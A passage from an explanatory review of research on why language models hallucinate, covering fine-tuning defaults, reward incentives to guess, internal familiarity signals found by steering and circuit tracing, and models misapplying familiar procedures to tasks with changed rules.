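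Kang and colleagues also reported exceptions. Adversarial images, which are altered slightly to mislead a network, produced larger representations and moved the predictions away from the constant. A network that estimated ages from photographs of faces followed the expected pattern when the pictures were blurred, but gave higher ages when the pictures were speckled instead. They suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. The default doesn't explain this error, because it applies only when usable signal is missing, and the speckles supplied a signal that was usable but misleading.

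### When confidence rises far from the data

An earlier theorem seems to contradict all this. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. They proved that if you take almost any input x and multiply it by a growing number α, the probability of some class k approaches certainty:

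p(k | αx) → 1 as α → ∞

Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region its class scores change at constant rates. An input that moves outward in a straight line eventually enters a region that it never leaves. The class whose score rises fastest there then pulls steadily ahead. If two classes have scores of 2α and α, the first has a probability of 1/(1 + e^−α), which is 73% at α = 1 and 99.995% at α = 10.

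Both results can be true because they concern different inputs. The theorem needs inputs that can grow without limit, and Hein and colleagues point out that it doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel brightness has a maximum. The Berkeley team used real or corrupted images within the normal range. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) also attributes the difference to the setting, and adds that many networks contain normalization layers, which stop internal values from growing without limit. Language models have such layers, and their inputs are words from a fixed vocabulary, so a question can't be scaled up in the way the theorem requires.

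The theorem still rules out the general claim that unfamiliar inputs make networks cautious. According to *Exactness at Inference*, reverting to a plausible constant is in some respects more dangerous than giving an output that is visibly out of range, because people are less likely to suspect an error.

### The blind guess in language models

The Berkeley team applied the idea to language models in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024). An ordinary image network has one training set, whereas a chatbot goes through pretraining and then fine-tuning on example answers. The team argues that the default therefore comes from the fine-tuning questions that the pretrained model could not already answer.

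For a familiar question, the pretrained model already links the question to its answer, and fine-tuning can build on that link. For an unfamiliar one there is little to build on. Training can still lower the loss by making the model produce whatever response works best on average across all the unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues call this an intelligent "blind guess":

P_unf(y) = the distribution P(y) that minimises the sum of L(P(y), sᵢ) over the unfamiliar examples (xᵢ, sᵢ)

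Here xᵢ is a question, y is a possible response, and sᵢ is the target answer or the reward rule for that question. The formula resembles the optimal constant solution but covers only the unfamiliar examples. The hypothesis is that the model learns P_unf during fine-tuning and reverts to it when a user asks something unfamiliar.

Kang and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the model did badly on it before fine-tuning. One test used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects with answers A to D. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on data with the correct answers spread evenly across the four letters, and another on data where the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were only B or C, in equal numbers. Both copies favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As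 the questions became less familiar, the first copy's predictions approached 25% for each letter, and the second's approached 50% each for B and C.

The researchers then fine-tuned three models on TriviaQA, a collection of short trivia questions, changing only the labels. The first model had the correct answer as the label for every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second had "I don't know" as the label for unfamiliar questions, and it said "I don't know" more often as the test questions became less familiar. The third had the same number of "I don't know" labels as the second, but on randomly chosen questions, and how often it said "I don't know" did not depend on how familiar a test question was.

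This last result means that a model can learn the phrase without learning when to use it, which agrees with Kalai and colleagues' argument about pretraining. In the successful TriviaQA run, the labels matched the gaps in the model's own knowledge. The model's selective abstention also shows that it had some internal sign of how familiar a question was.

### Changing the reward

The same team also used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The model gained 2 points for a right answer and lost 3 for a wrong one. In one version it also lost 3 points for abstaining, and in the other it lost none.

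A blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so its average reward is:

0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75

On average, a random guess scores better than −3 but worse than 0. As the questions became less familiar, the model guessed at random more often when it lost 3 points for abstaining, and abstained more often when it lost none. TriviaQA offers no answer options, so a blind guess is hardly ever right, but even a tiny chance of being right makes guessing worthwhile when abstaining loses as many points as an error. The models trained on TriviaQA changed in the same way.

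Kalai and colleagues showed that common tests reward guessing. The experiments by Kang, Wallace and colleagues show that a model learns to guess or abstain on unfamiliar questions depending on the reward. In the published version of their paper (2025), they report the same patterns for a second model, Mistral 7B.

Developers can't check every answer by hand, so they often train a reward model to score them, and this model also learns a default. If the unfamiliar claims in its training data all earned high scores, it gives high scores to claims it can't assess. Kang and colleagues trained one reward model on text from GPT-3.5 and another on text from Llama 2 7B itself. Llama's own text on unfamiliar subjects was mostly wrong and earned low scores, so the second reward model learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores. In biographies and plot summaries, a model trained by reinforcement learning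 with the second reward model made about as many true statements as one trained with the first, but far fewer false ones.

When asked for the premise of the puppet show *Sam and Friends*, a model trained only on example answers described a small, yellow, furry dog living with a boy named Jimmy. After reinforcement learning with the cautious reward model, the answer was "a series of short films featuring puppets". The second answer improved on the first by leaving out detail, and the model did not refuse to answer.

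### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

If fine-tuning on unfamiliar questions teaches a model to guess, it might also cause errors on questions the model would otherwise answer correctly. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this on PaLM 2-S, a Google model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They asked the model each question many times, with different examples in the prompt, and classified a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts.

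The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it fitted the known ones. Once it had learned them, it made more errors on other questions. A simple formula described test accuracy well:

accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the fine-tuning data made up of known facts that the model now answers correctly, and u is the share made up of unknown facts that it now answers correctly. The harm extended to other kinds of question. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are located could increase errors about who founded a company.

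Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". With the original answers, a model trained on equal parts known and unknown questions, with training stopped at the best moment, answered every test question and got 43.0% right. After the change, it answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Wrong answers therefore fell from 57% of all questions to about 22%, but right answers also fell, from 43% to about 36%.

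Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns to give answers that its own knowledge doesn't support. This fits the default-answer view, but Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) later found a different cause for much of the damage. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, they first reproduced the effect. As the model learned new facts, its accuracy on known facts outside the fine-tuning data fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak, but accuracy stayed stable when the training data contained no new facts.

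They then taught models the countries of made-up places. Some had names built from pieces of real place names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random labels, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If training on new facts lowers accuracy on known places by teaching a general habit of answering without knowledge, the drop should be the same for both types, since the model has to learn answers it did not know in both cases. With a million new facts, accuracy on known places fell by 39 points for the name-like places and by at most 4 for the random labels. With 10,000 facts and intermediate mixtures of the two, the drop grew steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the resemblance to real names increased.

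Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the new facts interfere with stored facts about similar names. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, a model may also place Milan in Greece. Self-distillation, which penalises changes in the model's output during fine-tuning, reduced the loss in the main experiment from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts.

These results weaken Gekhman and colleagues' study as evidence that models learn to guess, but they do not contradict the Berkeley team's TriviaQA experiments. Those experiments used questions the model had never been able to answer, while Kaplan and colleagues measured how often a model lost the ability to answer questions it once got right.

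Fine-tuning also doesn't reliably teach a model missing facts. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026), a fine-tuned model reached 80% accuracy on questions similar to its training data but recalled none of the facts about newly introduced entities with uncommon names. Kaplan and colleagues' models did learn new facts after enough repetition, so fine-tuning doesn't always fail.

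### From repetition to invention

A default answer need not be fluent. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) compared what older open models did when they ran out of facts. They had the models continue lists that began with lines such as "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", although the rings have only five. They distinguished three fallback behaviours: repeating earlier text word for word, producing degenerate text that repeats a pattern with small changes, and hallucinating new items.

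Small models mostly repeated themselves, while larger ones gave more correct items but also invented more. Longer pretraining had the same effect, and fine-tuning to follow instructions usually did too. On questions about people who don't exist, none of the Pythia models abstained, and the share of invented items rose from about 15% in those with under a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones.

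Asking for 25 items pushes a model to invent some, so Ivgi and colleagues also removed the number from the prompt. Larger Pythia models still invented more items per list than smaller ones (6.2 against 2.9) and repeated fewer (9.7 against 16.4). Within a single output, a 12-billion-parameter model typically moved in the opposite direction, from correct items to invented ones and then to repetition.

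Readers can spot a repeated item without checking any facts, but not an invented one, which may be part of why fluent errors became more prominent as models improved. Adding randomness to the choice of words, a common remedy for repetition, produced more hallucinations in place of repetitions. When Ivgi and colleagues told the instruction-tuned models to list only facts they were sure of, nearly all the models hallucinated more. Llama 3 70B was a partial exception because it often stopped early or changed the subject, but the share of false items among those it gave did not fall.

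### Why the default fits the question

Taken literally, the blind-guess formula can't describe a chatbot, because P_unf does not depend on the question. A model following the formula would sometimes answer "Who founded the company?" with a date, but models invent a founder for a company and an expansion for an acronym. This problem doesn't show up in the multiple-choice experiments, because the letters A to D are possible answers to every question.

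More plausibly, the default depends on the parts of the question that the model can use. For an unknown person's birthplace, it would be the distribution of birthplaces seen in training, written P(answer | kind of question), rather than a single distribution for all questions. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) found that small networks trained on made-up biographies pass through this state. The networks first learned how common each answer was for each type of attribute, such as university or place of birth. Accuracy then stayed near zero for a while before they began to link attributes to individuals.

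Something similar may happen inside a trained model each time it answers. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) had four models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters complete phrases such as "The capital of France is". Agarwal replaced the internal state at the last word with the state from a prompt about the language of France. From the middle layers on, this could change the answer from "Paris" to "French". Using the state from a prompt about the capital of Japan changed the answer to "Tokyo", but only 10 to 16 layers later. The kind of answer was therefore settled before the particular country took effect. If an unfamiliar name has little effect at the later stage, the model could give an answer of the right kind that is unrelated to the name. This is an extrapolation from the results, because Agarwal used well-known facts.

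Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*. They fine-tuned models on facts about invented people and measured attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each earlier word influences the next one. Learning new facts weakened attention to a person's name, so the answer depended more on the surrounding wording. Adding a few known facts late in training restored attention to the name and reduced errors. The researchers ran most of these tests on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and repeated the key experiments on models with up to 32 billion.

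However, Zucchet and colleagues found that as soon as the networks learned facts about individuals, they also became overconfident about people they had never seen. This doesn't fit even the revised version, in which a model should fall back on the range of typical birthplaces and be suitably unsure about a stranger. The overconfidence may arise because a new name partly resembles known ones and brings up facts about them, as Bergadena and Milan suggest. The answer would then not be simply a default, since it would reuse a stored pattern in the wrong place.

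The revised version is also harder to disprove, because almost any wrong answer fits it if it is the kind of answer the question asks for. The original version's most testable prediction was that changing the labels on unfamiliar examples would change the answers to unfamiliar questions, and that prediction held up.

### How far the results carry over

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their account explains answers to entirely unfamiliar questions better than answers to partly familiar ones, and that they fine-tuned each model for a single narrow task. A commercial assistant learns from many kinds of examples and rewards, so it may have many defaults, and outsiders usually can't inspect the data that produced them. Ivgi and colleagues add that products often add further checks to a model, so the product may behave quite differently from the model alone.

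Some of the findings have held in more realistic training. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and responses. Accuracy on known facts fell by 7.4 points from its peak with ordinary fine-tuning and by 1.7 with self-distillation. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Llama 3's developers matched its fine-tuning examples to what the model already knew from pretraining. GPT-5-mini often abstains on SimpleQA, so a current model's usual response to an obscure question can be to admit ignorance, though this result doesn't show which part of the training was responsible.

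Tests on code suggest that newer models have no single default. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), researchers gave 17 models 270 programming prompts, many of them about software components that don't exist. The table shows how often the models made something up instead of pointing out the problem.

| Non-existent component | All models | Largest models |
|---|---|---|
| JavaScript packages (npm) | 94% | 87% |
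| Rust packages | 87% | 84% |
| C header files | 76% | 68% |
| Go modules | 63% | 50% |
| Python packages (PyPI) | 63% | 50% |
| Java programming interfaces | 33% | 15% |

The largest models invented components less often, but the ranking of component types by rate of invention stayed the same. A uniform default would have produced similar rates for every type. Differences in the fine-tuning examples could explain the pattern, but so could differences between the components themselves. The npm collection holds millions of packages with arbitrary names, so a made-up name looks much like a real one, whereas Java's standard interfaces are fewer and better documented. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to retrain models with different labels for each type of component, as the Berkeley team did for trivia.

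## The view that models register unfamiliarity but answer anyway

The TriviaQA experiment by Kang, Wallace and colleagues implied that a model has some internal sign of how familiar a question is. Several research groups that have looked for this sign directly argue that a model often has an internal sign that it lacks the answer, and that it hallucinates because the sign fails to control the output.

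### Nonsense questions and self-prediction

In July 2020 the programmer Kevin Lacker put trick questions to GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model. When he asked how many eyes his foot had, GPT-3 answered, "Your foot has two eyes." Nick Cammarata and Arram Sabeti soon added examples to the prompt in which nonsense questions got the reply "yo be real". GPT-3 then gave that reply to new nonsense questions while still answering sensible ones. It could therefore distinguish the two to some extent, although it had not done so without the examples.

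The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter drew the opposite conclusion from similar questions, which he and David Bender had put to GPT-3. They asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, and it answered October 2016. Writing in *The Economist* in June 2022, Hofstadter called such answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea.

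In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to predict, from the question alone, the probability that they would answer it correctly, which they called P(IK), for "I know". The models did this well on the kinds of questions they had trained on. On new kinds, their predictions were still informative but less well calibrated. This shows that a model contains information about its own chances of success, but a chatbot without the extra training might not use it.

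### Directions for known and unknown names

To find such information inside a model, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. At each layer, a language model represents a token as a long list of numbers, x. Single numbers in the list are hard to interpret because each one contributes to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the list as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

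x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ + b

Each d is a fixed direction, each a is that direction's strength for the current token, and b is a constant. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and the number of strengths above zero, so only a few directions are active at a time. People can often name what these few directions have in common.

Ferrando and colleagues asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they dropped the rest. They then looked for directions that were active on only one of the two groups. The directions that best separated the groups did so for all four kinds of name and were in the middle layers. One direction was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on the altered names "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry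 Men".

The researchers then tested whether these directions affect behaviour. Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the model's representation while it processes a question:

x_new = x + αd

Adding the unknown-name direction made the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma refuse nearly every question, including one about a famous basketball player. Removing the direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Adding the known-name direction reduced them only slightly overall, but it could cause hallucinations. For example, the unmodified model declined to answer a question about an invented player called Wilson Brown, but it made up an answer when the known-name direction was added. The effects were similar but weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

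The dictionary came from the pretrained version of Gemma, yet its directions controlled refusals in the chat version. Ferrando and colleagues infer that post-training uses a distinction that pretraining already produced. This adds a step to the argument of Kalai and colleagues. Pretraining does not teach a model to abstain when it lacks a fact, but it may supply the information that later training needs to teach abstention.

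The directions also affect how the model looks up facts. Attention heads move information between words, and some of them normally carry facts from a name to the end of the question, where the answer begins. Steering the model towards "unknown" made these heads attend less to the name, even when the name was famous. Dang and colleagues found that models that had learned new facts similarly attended less to names.

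The added vector was about twice as long as the representation it changed, so the experiment shows what the directions can do under strong steering. Their normal influence may be smaller. Ferrando and colleagues also asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a given name. It leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and steering shifted this only a little. A model can thus have a direction that separates known from unknown names and still answer inaccurately when asked whether it knows a name.

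### The default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a fuller mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a replacement model that imitates Claude's internal processing with 30 million features, similar to the directions in Ferrando and colleagues' dictionary. They used it to map how features raise or lower one another on a given prompt, then checked the map by changing features in Claude itself.

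Their main example is an invented name, Michael Batkin. When the researchers gave Claude the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside the format of a conversation, it continued with "Pickleball". When a user asked the assistant which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure.

The features that mark a conversation between a user and an assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question is. A second group of features, for unfamiliar names, strengthens the "can't answer" features. These name features also seem to be on by default, because the pieces of the name and a general feature for first names are enough to activate them. Features related to sport push Claude to name a sport, but the "can't answer" features outweigh them, and Claude begins its apology.

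The name "Michael Jordan" activates features specific to Jordan, which then activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress both the unfamiliar-name and the "can't answer" features, so Claude answers "Basketball" instead of refusing.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by turning on the "known answer" features for the Batkin question. Claude then named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the same features for the Jordan question, Claude sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

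The same mechanism can fail without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not co-write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and a co-author of the study, Claude said it could not confidently name one.

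For Karpathy, several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active and held back the refusal, though they were weaker than for Jordan. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features strongly enough, Claude refused to answer. Claude seems to have recognised the name, which switched off the refusal, even though it did not know the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, calls this a "misfire" of the circuit. Once the refusal is off, Claude gives an answer that is plausible for a researcher in deep learning.

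The bare text model defaults to naming a sport, while the assistant defaults to a refusal that it learned in post-training. The blind-guess account predicts both defaults. The Karpathy case adds an explanation of why a model with a cautious default can still hallucinate.

The evidence for this explanation comes from a handful of prompts, and not every intervention worked. Turning on the unfamiliar-name features did not make Claude refuse the Jordan question, although the simple account suggests it should. Lindsey and colleagues had to push features far beyond their normal levels to get interesting effects, and they conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

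Anthropic's researchers got satisfying insight from their method on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose the published cases from those successes. Anthropic says the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. The Karpathy case therefore shows that one hallucination can arise this way, but we can't use it to estimate how many do.

### Steering with matched questions

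One difficulty with steering experiments is that questions a model can answer may differ from those it can't in many ways besides familiarity. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) uses pairs of questions that differ as little as possible. One question might be "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" and the other might ask the same about a made-up novel called *Starlight Reverie*. The researchers built similar pairs for two other reasons to abstain, which were that the question was ambiguous because it lacked a detail such as a year, or that the request was harmful.

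For each reason they took 64 pairs and calculated the average internal representation of each side. The abstention direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length one:

r = (average for questions to decline) − (average for questions to answer)

They then steered Qwen3-4B, a small open model that writes out its reasoning before answering, and tested it on 128 other pairs for each reason. In the middle layers, adding the direction for made-up names increased abstention and subtracting it reduced abstention. Random directions of the same length had no clear effect. Directions calculated from unmatched questions in separate datasets worked less well than those from matched pairs.

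The three directions also overlapped. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine between the directions for made-up names and for harmful requests was 0.19. This is small, but two random directions in a space this size typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero.

Because of this overlap, weakening a model's safety refusals could also make it hallucinate more. For example, Qwen initially wrote in its reasoning that it did not recall a character named Susie Trenton in the film *When We First Met*, and it did not name an actress. After Itai and colleagues subtracted the direction for harmful requests, it answered that "Emily Lacey" played the part, though neither the character nor the actress exists.

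This result also makes the directions harder to interpret. If a direction derived from harmful requests can stop a model from admitting ignorance, part of what the researchers steered may be a general tendency to decline. Such a tendency would also explain why adding the directions made Qwen decline more questions it could have answered. Itai and colleagues leave open what the directions represent. They tested only two small models, and they built their test questions the same way as the questions they used to find the directions.

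### Why the refusal can lose

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines why a model would answer a question despite having information that the question has no answer. The study used ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and 1,000 questions from each of three tests. The first test has questions with no definitive answer, the second pairs questions with passages that may not contain the answer, and the third has questions that require several documents, one of which may be missing.

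Just before a model began its reply, Nguyen and colleagues compared the highest-scoring token that would begin an answer, c*, with the highest-scoring token that would begin an abstention, a*:

Δ = score(c*) − score(a*)

A positive Δ means the model leans towards answering, and the sign of Δ matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases. A randomly chosen answerable question also had a higher Δ than a randomly chosen unanswerable one 81% of the time on average (an AUROC of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation). Even so, Δ was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst.

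Δ is approximately a sum of contributions from the model's attention heads and other processing units, so the researchers could look for the parts that matter most. They attached an adjustable gate to each part and tuned the gates to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then added pressure to open all the gates and, separately, to close them. The parts whose gates resisted the pressure made up the "commit-abstain circuit", which was about 5% of all parts in the median model.

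Parts that promote answering tended to lie in earlier layers than parts that promote abstention. Moderately amplifying the abstention parts made the models answer fewer unanswerable questions (20%, down from about 30%) but decline more answerable ones (about 42%, up from 32%). Extremely amplifying the answering parts nearly eliminated unnecessary abstention, but the models still answered many unanswerable questions even when the abstention parts were amplified by a factor of 1,000. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the push to answer builds up first and that the later correction is often too weak to reverse it.

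In one of their own experiments, removing the parts labelled as promoting answers made models answer more often, the opposite of what the labels predict. It switched 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. This happens because the gates sort parts by how their contributions differ between answerable and unanswerable questions, and a part labelled as promoting answers may also help a model recognise when to abstain. The circuit therefore divides less cleanly into parts that promote answering and parts that promote abstaining than the labels suggest.

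The evidence that models leave useful information unused is stronger. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier to decide from the circuit's activity whether the model should answer. The classifier was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of Δ. Some of this gain may come from learning the style of the three tests, since it was trained on labelled examples from them. But the classifier also beat Δ on two tests it had not seen, by 6.9 percentage points on average.

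These experiments used unanswerable questions, which differ somewhat from unfamiliar ones. A model has to compare the question with the passage to detect that a date is missing, but it needs some trace of what is in its memory to detect that it never learned a birthday. Nguyen and colleagues also did not study wrong answers to questions that have a right answer, and most of the acronym and birthday errors discussed earlier are of this kind.

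### Knowing the name and knowing the facts

The Karpathy example suggests that recognising a name differs from having a particular fact. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured both in four versions of Bielik, a family of Polish language models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The test covered athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones in each category. One invented name was "Roman Lewandowicz", which resembles that of the footballer Robert Lewandowski.

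Brzezinka asked who or what each name was and recorded the activity of the model's artificial neurons before it produced an answer. The idea was that recalling something might concentrate activity in fewer neurons than making something up. If aᵢ is the activity of neuron i, its share of the total is:

pᵢ = aᵢ² / (a₁² + … + aₙ²)

One measure of concentration is the sum of the squared shares, p₁² + … + pₙ². It equals 1 if a single neuron accounts for all the activity and 0.01 if 100 neurons contribute equally. Another is the entropy of the shares, which rises as activity spreads out. Neither requires labelled examples to compute, although Brzezinka used labels to pick the layer and the measure that worked best.

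The table compares these measures with the models' answers about the 42 famous athletes. Brzezinka sampled five answers per athlete and had another language model, Claude, judge them. The answers about an athlete count as correct only if all five passed.

| Bielik model | AUROC, famous vs invented athletes | Correct under strict judging | Correct under lenient judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.95 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
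| 4.5B | 0.98 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7B | 0.96 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11B | 0.97 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

Even the smallest model's activity separated famous from invented athletes almost perfectly, but the model got none of the famous ones entirely right. Strict judging exaggerates the failure somewhat, because it also marked wrong some answers that the length limit had cut off. Under lenient judging, the number of athletes the models got right still rose more than fivefold from the smallest model to the largest, while the familiarity signal hardly changed. A typical error was to identify Lewandowski correctly and then credit him with a world championship he never won.

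The signal separated famous athletes from obscure real ones equally well (0.97 to 1.00), so it was not just a response to strange spellings. But it also partly separated obscure athletes from invented ones (0.70 to 0.82), although the models should know almost nothing about either. Some of the signal therefore probably reflects the form of the name.

Within the group of famous athletes, the concentration of activity did not reliably predict which answers would be right. A classifier trained on the largest model's internal states did better, with an AUROC of 0.93. But the model answered wrongly for only nine athletes in that comparison, and results for the other models were inconsistent, so Brzezinka treats this as suggestive at most. Ferrando and colleagues had found a direction in a small Gemma chat model that predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. It was most active on text about undisclosed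 or unknown information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. Models may have some internal sign that an answer will be wrong, separate from the familiarity of the name, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for a familiarity signal.

The Bielik models almost never acted on the familiarity signal. In 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of them obscure or invented, they refused twice and hedged once. The prompt asked for a one-sentence answer, which may have discouraged abstention, but this cannot fully explain the result because Google's Gemma-4-12B often refused under the same prompt. Gemma refused in all five samples for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and only 7 of the famous ones. Brzezinka attributes the difference to how developers tuned the models, which is plausible, though the two families also differ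 in their pretraining.

### The case against an internal sign of ignorance

According to *Incentives or Ontology?*, models have no sign of unfamiliarity to act on. A transformer learns which words occur together, so "Socrates" ends up near "Plato" and "Athens" in its internal space, but it never compares words with the things they refer to. Following these associations usually produces true statements where the training text is dense. Where it is sparse, the model fills the gap with whatever keeps the text coherent, and nothing in it detects the gap.

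The argument includes a response to the objection that models have measurable uncertainty. According to this response, a low probability for the next word indicates only that the word has little precedent in the training data. Frequent phrases get high probabilities whether or not they are true. On this account, a model that learns to output "I don't know" has only learned another pattern of text and has no internal basis for determining when the phrase is appropriate.

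The steering experiments are hard to reconcile with that last claim. Gemma has a direction that is active on names it can't recall facts about, and changing that direction changes whether it refuses. Gemma-4-12B refuses mostly when it should. Both results require an internal difference between familiar and unfamiliar names that can affect the output. A model can use this difference to abstain whether or not it amounts to knowledge of its own ignorance.

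A defender of the argument could reply that familiarity is itself a statistical trace of the training text. This seems right, and it is also why the signal fails as it does. Karpathy's name appears in a lot of text, so it counts as familiar whether or not the model has stored the titles of his papers. Models therefore do have an internal correlate of ignorance, contrary to the argument, but the argument does point to a real weakness in it.

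*Incentives or Ontology?* proposes a "Licensing Oracle", an external program that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and forces the model to abstain if the claim fails. The paper reports that this prevented all false answers in its tests and takes the result as proof that only an external check can do so. The result shows that such a check can work for facts in the store, but leaves open whether internal signals are useful. The store also can't settle questions that it doesn't cover.

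The experiments on internal signals have a similar limit, because they mostly concern names. A model can be familiar with a name but lack the fact in question, and models also make errors when they give the right answer a high probability. None of these studies compared models with people, so it is unclear whether the signal resembles a person's feeling of knowing. The signal may not help at all with new combinations such as the base-nine sum, because every part of the question is familiar.

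## The view that models reuse familiar patterns where a problem needs fresh reasoning

Another group of researchers thinks models fail because they learn procedures tied to the common version of a task. On this view, when a question changes one of the rules, the model still follows the usual procedure and produces a well-formed answer to the usual problem. This could explain why a model would get a sum in base nine wrong. Missing facts, default answers and ignored signals of ignorance don't explain that error, because the sum contains no rare name that a model could fail to recognize and the question provides plenty of information.

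In base nine, for example, 27 + 62 is 100, because the right column adds up to nine and so does the left once the 1 is carried. Adding out of base-ten habit gives 89, which can't be right because base nine has no digit 9, but no step in ordinary addition checks for that. The habit often does no harm because it fails only when a column adds up to nine or more, so 12 + 34 is 46 in both bases.

If this view is right, accuracy should depend on how common a rule is in the training text as well as how hard the task is. Many of the wrong answers should be correct for the usual version of the problem.

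### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, took eleven tasks that models of the time handled fairly well and changed a rule in each, whereas ordinary tests change only the questions. For example, a model that has learned addition in general should do about as well in base nine as in base ten, but one that has learned only base-ten addition should do much worse.

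A model could also fail because it misunderstood the new rule, so each task came with an easier question about the rule itself. For base nine, the model had to give the next number (after 18 comes 20). The table gives the accuracy of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 when prompted to think step by step.

| Task | Usual rule | Changed rule | Check on the changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit sums, in base 9 instead of 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
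| Predicting a program's output, with list positions counted from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Placing objects in a room, with the compass turned by 180 degrees | 98.0% | 9.0% | 100.0% |
| Writing code that draws an object, upside down | 86.0% | 51.0% | 99.0% |
| Drawing conclusions from premises that contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |

GPT-4 passed nearly all the checks, so misunderstanding can't explain most of the drop. In the drawing task, the check was a line at the top of the picture. When told to flip the image, GPT-4 moved the line correctly but often still drew the house in the same picture the right way up.

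The changed tasks may also be slightly harder. Wu and colleagues concede that base-nine sums have more digits on average than base-ten ones, but this difference is small compared with the fall in accuracy from 98% to 39%. Their results for other bases track how common a base is more closely than how difficult it is. Without step-by-step prompting, GPT-4 got 82.3% of sums right in base 8 and 63.0% in base 16, which are both common in computing. It got 23.4% right in base 9 and 38.4% in base 11, which are closer to ten but rarer. Google's PaLM-2 did better with north and south swapped (95%) than with the usual compass (84%), possibly because several plotting programs count downwards from the top of the screen.

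One worked example raised GPT-4's accuracy on base-8 addition from 60.2% to 97.3%, and sixteen raised its accuracy in base 9 from 38.6% to 88.4%. Wu and colleagues emphasize that the gains levelled off before the gap with base 10 closed. But a single example can hardly teach base-8 addition to a model that has no grasp of it, so GPT-4 probably had much of the procedure already and did not apply it without an example. Wu and colleagues also reject a strict choice between reasoning and reciting. Models that did better on the usual tasks generally did better on the changed ones too, which suggests that some of the skill carries over.

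### Ciphers with likely and unlikely answers

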